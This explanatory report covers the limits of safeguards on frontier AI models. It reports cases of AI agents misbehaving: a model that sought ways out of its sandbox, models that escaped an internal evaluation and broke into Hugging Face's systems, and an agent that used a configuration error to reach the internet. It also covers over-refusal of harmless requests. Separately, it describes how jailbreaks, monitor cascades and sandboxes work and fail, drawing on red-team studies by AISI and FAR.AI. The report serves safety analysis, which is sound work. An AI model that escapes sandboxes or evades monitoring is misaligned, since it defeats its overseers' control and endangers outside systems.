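# Known limitations of safeguards on frontier AI models

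## What the safeguards are and how they can fail

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them to write text and code, answer expert questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep such a model from causing serious harm. That harm can come from people misusing the model or from what researchers call misalignment, where the model pursues aims or uses means that its developer and users did not intend.

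Developers build model-level safeguards into the model itself, by filtering the data it learns from or training it to refuse certain requests. They put system-level safeguards around the model, such as automated filters, account checks, monitoring and isolation from the internet. The distinction matters because some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's system-level safeguards.

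### The harms in question

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident. It focuses mainly on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the autonomy of the models.

The central idea for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available tools. OpenAI has three CBRN tiers. The middle tier is for a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The top tier is for a model that could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the work without human intervention. A safeguard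 has to keep that help from would-be attackers and still let a biology student ask how a virus enters a cell. OpenAI puts most of its effort into biology and chemistry. A nuclear weapon also requires classified knowledge and fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply.

In the cyber domain, a safeguard must stop a model from making large, sophisticated attacks easier to mount or more damaging. A model reaches OpenAI's middle tier if it removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human guidance. Deciding what to block is difficult because engineers have to find a flaw before they can repair it, just as attackers have to find it before they can exploit it.

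Autonomy risks, which OpenAI covers under "loss of control", can arise without a malicious user. People may be unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, or the model may do by itself what would count as extortion or theft if a human did it. Safeguards against these risks are meant to keep the model within the limits people have set, even when going outside them would help it finish its task.

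### One request, layer by layer

Suppose that someone with an ordinary account asks a chatbot for help in making a dangerous pathogen.

The earliest safeguard is applied before training, when the developer removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model will not learn it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review with input from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge this useful, particularly for open-weight models. They also note that curators make errors and that the method is hard to apply at scale.

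If the model has the knowledge anyway, the next safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, including those deliberately constructed to get round this training. This works much of the time. A jailbreak, also called a bypass, is a way of getting the help regardless, and a universal jailbreak is one that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks are much more worrying because an attacker who has found one doesn't need to start again with each new question.

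A classifier is a smaller automated system, separate from the model, that labels a request or an answer as harmful or harmless and can block it. Developers can use one to check requests before the model produces anything and another to catch answers that the model should have refused to give. Bengio and colleagues call such filters very effective, but note that they take extra computing power and that some attacks defeat them. Classifiers also block some harmless requests by mistake, and these errors are called false positives.

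A developer can also check accounts and reserve its most dangerous capabilities for people it has vetted. OpenAI runs two such programmes, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for the life sciences. Our imagined questioner is in neither, so the stricter settings apply.

Finally, the developer can review past use of its models. OpenAI has AI agents and human reviewers search its traffic for users who seem to be working on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Reviewing later lets investigators combine evidence from several accounts, where each message on its own might look innocent. They can then close the accounts, but the users keep any answers they have already received.

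### An agent at work

An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to finish a task. It may run programs, read files and send messages for hours, so there is no single answer to check.

The developer of an AI agent starts by limiting what the agent can reach. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment built for this purpose. Permissions determine which files, tools and networks the agent may use inside or outside the sandbox, and which actions need approval. For example, OpenAI's staff generally have to run its coding agent, Codex, with a feature that assesses risky-looking actions and refers them back to the user.

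Sandbox restrictions come under more strain as agents become more persistent. OpenAI found that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction. A newer model built for long tasks often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

Live monitoring is meant to catch the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a cascade of monitors. Lightweight detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. By October the cascade had four automated layers backed by human response, according to OpenAI's *How we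 detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In August OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power it was monitoring.

The last safeguard is human intervention. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

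### How OpenAI combines the layers

Defence in depth means layering several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Safety engineers often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, applies the principle to the company's whole development process and is one of the fullest public descriptions of a current system.

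*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI names four layers of protection: alignment (training the model to behave as its developer intends), isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with response. OpenAI changes how much it relies on each layer as a model moves from research to release, and both the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move.

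| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers, investigation afterwards |

OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three nested barriers: a sandbox for the workload, a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster. It does this partly because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, especially in models that have not finished their safety training. Research also involves larger set-ups than a customer would normally run, such as a team of 10,000 agents that OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem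 in mathematics.

Internal deployment removes much of that protection. The model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages and source code, and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk. Before internal deployment, staff test whether the model tends to evade restrictions and whether monitors can follow its actions. They also install the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that will be used in the public release. Public release adds users who want the model to do harm. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI brings in outside testers.

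An off switch called Control Room can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function into their program. If Control Room goes down, output from frontier research models stops too.

This is a company's description of its own safeguards, and most of it covers how they are designed rather than how well they work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

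### When stronger safeguards become compulsory

Developers do not apply every safeguard to every model. Most large developers have adopted rules that require particular safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, a company might commit to tighter security, restrictions on use and real-time monitoring once a model can meaningfully help novices create and use CBRN weapons.

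OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, High and Critical capability. The company does not release a model that reaches High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework's reasoning is that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous even when only the company has access to it.

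OpenAI has deliberately treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule the possibility out, and it regards any one test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. It took this approach with Astra, a model it developed in 2026. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and extended live monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. More than three weeks after the stricter rules took effect, on 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

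The weak point is how developers decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They choose their own thresholds and mostly run the tests themselves, and Bengio and colleagues observe that developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk found in aviation or nuclear power. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the tests underestimate a model's abilities, the developer would release it with weaker safeguards than it needs, even if all of them worked as designed.

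### Five kinds of failure

"The safeguard failed" can mean five quite different things, and they call for different repairs.

The most familiar failure is the bypass, in which a safeguard is running but a user or the model gets past it. A user can jailbreak a chatbot, and an agent can find a way out of its own sandbox. Developers look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, or making authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research environments. Bypasses remain common enough that Bengio and colleagues do not regard any current safeguard as reliable in all contexts.

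Developers sometimes switch a safeguard off. This can be justified during testing, because testers can't measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to attempt one. The safety of the test then depends on whatever protections remain. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

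A safeguard that works well in one setting may also be missing from the setting where a problem occurs. Before its changes in the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and left some other work involving tools unmonitored. Improving the existing monitors would not have helped with that work, because none were installed there.

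Safeguards can also act too late. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and question an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The month before, OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for its most serious alerts. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. A 35-second off switch does little about this kind of delay, because the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order.

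The fifth failure is that safeguards block legitimate work. False positives most affect people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as vaccine researchers and security engineers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that closing suspicious accounts can also hinder AI safety research. A defender who cannot get help takes longer to fix a flaw, and a safeguard that annoys enough paying customers will come under pressure inside the company that runs it. The usual remedy is vetted access, which leaves part of the task of telling legitimate users from malicious ones to the vetting process.

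### The arithmetic of layers

The case for defence in depth is a multiplication. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form: if each layer misses an attack with a certain probability, and the layers fail independently, then the chance that the attack gets through is the product of those probabilities. Take three layers that each miss 10% of attacks:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

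One attack in a thousand gets past all three safeguards, so together they work rather well, even though each is mediocre alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a similar example in which the probability of failure is one in ten billion.

If three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Independence means that an attack that beats one layer is no more likely than any other to beat the next. If the same 10% of attacks beat every layer, then 10% get through, a hundred times as many, and two of the three layers add no protection.

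Between those extremes, even a small shared weakness accounts for most of the attacks that get through. Suppose that 2% of attacks defeat every layer for the same reason, that the layers are independent for the other 98%, and that each layer still misses 10% overall. Each layer must then miss about 8.2% of the other attacks, and all three together miss only about 0.05% of them. But slightly over 2% of all attacks get through, some twenty times the figure for full independence. A developer who tested each layer separately would measure a 10% miss rate every time and could not tell which of these three situations it was in.

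The evidence so far gives little reason to assume that layers of safeguards fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reviews an earlier test of seven defensive layers around one open-weight model. The layers tended to miss the same attacks, and more attacks got through than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict.

Attackers can also try again. At a success rate of 0.1%, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Closing accounts is therefore useful even when it comes too late to stop a particular attempt, because it limits the number of attempts.

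False positives also accumulate. If three layers each independently block 1% of harmless requests, together they block almost 3%. Independence therefore improves security, but legitimate users would have fewer requests blocked if all the layers made the same mistakes.

Developers can at least design safeguards to be independent of one another. 日本時事新聞 reports that after the September breach, OpenAI added independent blocks at two separate layers rather than relying on correcting the one setting that had let the agent out.

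## British government tests that found a bypass in every system

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. As part of this work, AISI attacks the safeguards on frontier models and tells the developers what it finds. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is AISI's first public account of two years of testing and draws on research into more than 30 systems. The testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they attacked, though some systems had become much harder to break.

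### How the testers work

AISI tests safeguards by agreement with the developers, who give it far more help than a criminal would get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one project on safeguards against biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers its internal rules on biological misuse, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and versions of its models without some of their usual guardrails. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off individual safeguards so that they could probe the others separately.

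In each round, the testers looked for universal jailbreaks and OpenAI then strengthened the system. The two teams met roughly once a week, and AISI's findings went into more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of these led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others exposed setup mistakes in the product that let harmful material in or out without triggering any check.

AISI counts a jailbreak as a success only if it is universal and the answers it produces are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. OpenAI also concentrates on universal jailbreaks, because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model.

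Because the testers eventually break every system, a pass-or-fail result can't show which safeguards are stronger. AISI therefore records how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work, Xander Davies called this measure a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Testers tried to get help with biological misuse from both. An expert found a jailbreak for the earlier system in 10 minutes and for the later one in just over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

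AISI attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of safeguards. Several companies had added new safety training and real-time monitoring, and had put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks quickly. But biology is among the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI's other results vary widely.

| What the testers attacked | Time to a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|
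| Earlier of two leading systems, biological requests | 10 minutes | AISI |
| Later of the two, biological requests | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| One model, biological requests | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| Recent model from a developer with strong safeguards | About 5 hours | Davies |
| Recent model from a developer with weaker safeguards | About 30 minutes | Davies |

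The gap between subjects within one model is about thirtyfold, almost as large as the improvement between the two systems. A classifier that looks for dangerous biology does not block other kinds of request. Some subjects are also easier to defend because they have few legitimate uses, so a developer can block more without inconveniencing honest customers. AISI found that even within a single category of misuse, some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

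AISI found that more capable models resisted attack only slightly better on average, although they might be expected to be better at recognising what an attacker wants. Using data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, it compared how well models withstood a selection of the competitors' attacks with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and the effect was far smaller than fortyfold.

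AISI concludes that safeguards are strong mainly where companies have put effort and money into them. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its developer monitors it with a weaker model that can't keep up. One science test and one competition are a narrow basis for a general rule. The thirtyfold gap within a single model is better evidence, because the model was equally capable in both tests and only the protection differed.

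### The 2026 models

In 2026 the published results shifted towards cyberattacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and described AISI's findings in the system card, the safety document that developers publish with a model. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It got the model to give prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model was working as an agent over many steps.

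OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI could not confirm that they worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. The version OpenAI released blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside red-teamers had found and OpenAI had verified. That result covers only jailbreaks these teams had already reported, so it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one.

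AISI tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several rounds. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In every round they found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and the model seemed to lose none of its skill. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

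These results contrast with the scores from OpenAI's own safety tests. On difficult cyber requests, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with OpenAI's policy about 98% of the time when the examples came from real use and 99.8% when they were synthetic. These rates give little assurance if an attacker can spend an afternoon looking for the exceptions and then reuse what works. OpenAI's monitoring system, tested separately on difficult examples, caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. This is consistent with AISI's finding that biology is better defended.

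OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company retested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, and the classifiers add further protection. On a cyber safety test based on ordinary chats, however, OpenAI recorded a slightly lower score for Astra than for Sol, at 97% against 98%. Refusal rates on OpenAI's own tests can't extend AISI's series, which measures how long an outside expert needs to find a new jailbreak.

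AISI also depends on developers for access to their models. Anthropic had previously given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with early versions of its safeguards. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. Only selected organisations in the United States could use that model at first. AISI can still find weaknesses in a model after its release, but it is then too late to have them fixed before anyone uses the model.

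### What expert hours leave out

AISI's testers can develop an attack much faster than most people could, because they have been doing this for years and practice carries over from one model to the next. OpenAI notes that the private red-teamers it hires repeatedly also build up knowledge and techniques. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

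The testers also work without the risk of being caught. In 2025, OpenAI turned off account bans for them, so they could keep trying however often they failed. By the end of that project, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. An ordinary user who triggered that many would probably have been banned before finishing. The number of expert hours needed to find a jailbreak doesn't reflect this protection, although bans may be the safeguard that matters most against an unskilled attacker.

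The fortyfold comparison also covers two different tasks. Testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a bypass that was already public, and the seven hours inventing a new one. The 10 minutes exclude the time that the inventors of the public bypass had spent on it. "40 times harder" is therefore too precise, though the later system was still clearly better defended, since it forced an expert to do original work.

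A high figure can also be misleading because jailbreaks can be reused. If someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop, other people may be able to apply it in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness. The number of hours measures the first attacker's effort, while the effort for everyone else depends on how widely the jailbreak spreads and how quickly the developer reacts.

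Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, the AISI team had developed more sophisticated attacks in response. The number of expert hours needed to break a safeguard therefore depends on how skilled attackers are at the time. If a 2025 system and a 2026 system each take six hours to break, the 2026 safeguards may well be stronger, because the people attacking them have had another year to learn.

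In February 2026 AISI reported that attackers can automate the search for bypasses. Computing power or money would then be a better measure than human hours of how much effort an attack takes. Defenders can automate the search too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of one chip running for about 80 years, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark, which fell to zero after OpenAI's repairs. But AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every round on the same model, so OpenAI's search had not found them all.

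### Are safeguards improving fast, or has none held?

There is good evidence that safeguards are improving fast for some developers and some subjects, but much weaker evidence of a general trend. The fortyfold figure comes from one pair of systems and from a subject where companies had made a special effort. The 2026 results, six hours for GPT-5.5 and often a matter of hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, are in the same range as the seven hours from 2025, but they concern cyberattacks. Davies had put the time for harmful requests outside biology at about 10 minutes on one earlier model, so cyber safeguards have probably caught up a good deal. It is hard to say more because the tests covered different models, subjects and levels of access.

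No system's safeguards have held in AISI's tests, but the testers had inside information and, in the 2025 project with OpenAI, protection from bans. Skilled people in that position can get through, but the tests did not show that an ordinary user can, or that anyone has caused serious harm by doing so. Developers also fixed many of the weaknesses before release. It is more troubling that AISI expects there are more undiscovered jailbreaks like those it found in GPT-5.6 Sol, because fixing them one at a time won't make a model safe from someone prepared to keep looking.

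The value of a delay of several hours depends on the attacker. OpenAI's main concern in biology is a novice who would need repeated, tailored help to produce a known threat. Such a person may be unable to develop a jailbreak that takes an expert most of a day, and frequent refusals or a ban could end the attempt. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worries about mid-tier states and criminal groups as well as less skilled individuals. For a state or a large criminal group, getting past the best current safeguards looks like a modest expense, because it can pay an expert for a day's work, open new accounts and share the result internally.

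AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but it argues that they can delay it. A given capability gets cheaper to develop every year, so someone will eventually offer it without protection, perhaps in an open-weight model. Strong safeguards on the leading systems can delay attackers from getting cheap and easy access to it, which gives defenders time to prepare. But this works only if all the systems with that capability are well protected. If one developer's model takes five hours to break and a comparable model from another takes 30 minutes, a sensible attacker will use the second.

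## One set of attacks on four competing models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the same attacks on four leading models and published the results under the developers' names. Its AI Security Leaderboard ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI uses a fixed set of attacks so that companies can be compared, and estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend, whereas AISI measures the hours that experts need to break a system.

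### How the test worked

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to draft 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests ask for specific technical information without giving a reason, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

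The team then assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program picked 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Every attack was a script that did not change in response to the model's answers.

Trying every attack with every request on all four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the team eliminated weak attacks early. In the first round, it kept attacks that succeeded on at least half of eight requests in a domain. It tried those attacks on 24 new requests and again kept the ones that succeeded on at least half. It then tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. The first round alone took 240,000 prompts, which is consistent with the "several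 hundred thousand" in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

Automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough harmful detail. People labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The jailbreak counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Nobody checked whether the harmful information was correct, so the leaderboard doesn't measure uplift.

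### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

These totals include every attack that was universal in at least one domain. Of the expert's attacks, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones.

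The announcement exaggerates the Grok result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The $58 is the average cost of an attack that works in at least one domain, and Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Without an attack, all four models refused nearly every request. The researchers gave each model every request ten times, and no model answered any of the 180 openly malicious requests. Of the 180 technical requests, Grok answered 15 at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude answered none. The models differed much more in how well their refusals held up under attack.

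Biology was the one domain where even Grok and Gemini resisted the attacks. Their systems stopped most plain biological requests before the model began to answer (at least 97% for Gemini and 80% for Grok), but neither stopped any cyber requests at that stage. Claude Fable 5 stopped every harmful request in all five domains this way. Early blocking can't fully explain the two strong results, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol stopped few requests about chemicals or explosives before answering, and the team still found no universal jailbreak in either domain.

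Grok's improvement over its previous version was selective. The expert's attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains the newer model had about as many as before, or more. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution about the leaderboard, that developers had started with biology because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it. The boundary between harmless and dangerous questions is also clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

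The leaderboard does not measure false positives, so a model that refused every question would rank first. Gleave gave a mild example of a false positive. When he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched in December, that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

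### What "none found" proves

A search that finds nothing can still put a limit on how common successful attacks are. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, such a run of failures would be very unlikely, and it would happen less than 5% of the time for any p above roughly 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) So after n failures and no successes, we can say with 95% confidence that:

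p < 3/n

After 1,000 failed tries, the success rate is below about 0.3%, so an attacker would need more than 333 tries on average. At $10 a try, a success would cost more than about $3,300 on average.

The testers in this example would have spent $10,000, about three times the $3,300 they could report. If they spent another $10,000 and still found nothing, the reported figure would double, although the model had not changed. A result of "none found below $3,300" therefore depends partly on the testers' budget.

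The result also describes an average. If the true success rate were 0.3% per try, an attacker who made 100 tries for $1,000 would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

FAR.AI used the same rule but calculated the price in more detail. Testing one attack takes many prompts, because an attacker who wants a reusable method has to check that it works across a domain. FAR.AI assumed that, to limit the cost, the attacker would try each attack on eight requests and then test only the promising ones on about a hundred. It also adjusted for attacks that were close copies of one another. Where it found no universal jailbreak, it assumed three expected successes in the whole search, as the 3/n rule does, and arrived at $14,200.

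Timm and colleagues describe this as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. That is too strong, because the calculation only gives a lower bound on the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,500.

The figure is also the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including Grok and Gemini in biology. So it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is stronger than Grok in biology.

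Comparing $58 with $14,000 also mixes two methods. The $58 is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, while the $14,200 comes from the model of a thrifty attacker. Under that model, finding a universal jailbreak outside biology costs between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. The gap is then at least 69-fold for Grok and at least 24-fold for Gemini. These gaps are still very large, but the announcement's "hundredfold" holds only for some comparisons.

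The success rates are easier to compare than the costs because they don't depend on prices. Of the random attacks, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini. For each of the other two models, the upper bound from the 3/n rule is about 0.3%. That difference is too large to be due to chance.

These findings apply only to attacks like those FAR.AI tried. It deliberately left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each refusal, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Adaptive attacks are also the most likely to defeat a strong model. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of their tests, and a bypass of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards led to its withdrawal. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks.

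Simpler tests have also succeeded. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports on four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. A tester can get such help without a universal jailbreak, so this doesn't contradict FAR.AI's zero counts, but it shows that those counts offer little reassurance against someone who needs only a few answers.

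### Why the weakest model matters

FAR.AI argues that the safety of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest frontier model that an attacker can reach. In the announcement, FAR.AI describes a race in which an attacker who moves from model to model may give up, attract a security team's attention or find a model whose safeguards fail.

The argument assumes that the weaker model can give useful help. FAR.AI did not test this, and researchers disagree about how much a jailbreak damages a model's answers. Gleave cited an experiment at ETH Zurich in which accuracy fell by up to 92%, and later work at Anthropic that found almost no loss in newer models. If the later result holds generally, attackers lose little accuracy by jailbreaking a model, though they may still get worse answers if they choose a less capable one. They can also use open-weight models, which the first leaderboard does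 not include. Better safeguards on Grok and Gemini would remove the easiest targets among the four models tested, but attackers would still have other options.

As a remedy, FAR.AI proposes a common minimum for developers, the *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. A developer meets it by deploying reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds reliably elicits practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. If a model falls short, people can break it with attacks that competing models already withstand, but meeting the standard does not make a model secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

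FAR.AI also claims that known defences would close the gap. It recommends monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers separately, training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing attacks in combination. Companies have published all these methods, and some already use them.

The results in biology are good evidence for this claim, since Google and SpaceXAI evidently could protect one domain well. But FAR.AI did not add the missing safeguards to Grok or Gemini and repeat the test. The strongest systems also took more than a year of work. Biology may be a poor guide to cybersecurity, where malicious code often resembles ordinary software. Gleave said that developers can't block a wide range of harmless requests in cybersecurity, because programming brings in much of their revenue.

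FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. None of the four appears to have replied publicly. Gleave said that one developer may treat a universal jailbreak as a top priority, while another may reply that fixing it is not on its roadmap. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that confidentiality agreements often keep researchers from publishing what they find. FAR.AI itself has working relationships with many developers, whose models it tests before release.

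### Newer models and other tests

The models that FAR.AI tested now have successors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, using attacks that come partly from public competitions. Its results from November 2026 cover two new OpenAI models and one from Google:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
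| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model is still the easiest of the three to break. On this measure, biology is no longer the better-defended subject for any of them. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguards after 11 attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra's after 24. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

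Two days before FAR.AI published its leaderboard, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. FAR.AI, by contrast, found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of its four models. These results can both be true, because Cisco's researchers could count some information on one subject as a success, while FAR.AI required detailed answers to at least 54 of 72 requests. Cisco's testers also developed the conversation as it went on, which FAR.AI's fixed scripts could not do.

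The headline of that story gives success rates of up to 88%, which matches the highest rate in Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a study of 15 models that included versions older than those FAR.AI tested. Success rates for multi-turn attacks ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of single-turn attacks and 11.16% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. Against GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Settings also affected the results, with attacks on one version of Grok succeeding at a rate almost 45 percentage points lower when its reasoning mode was on.

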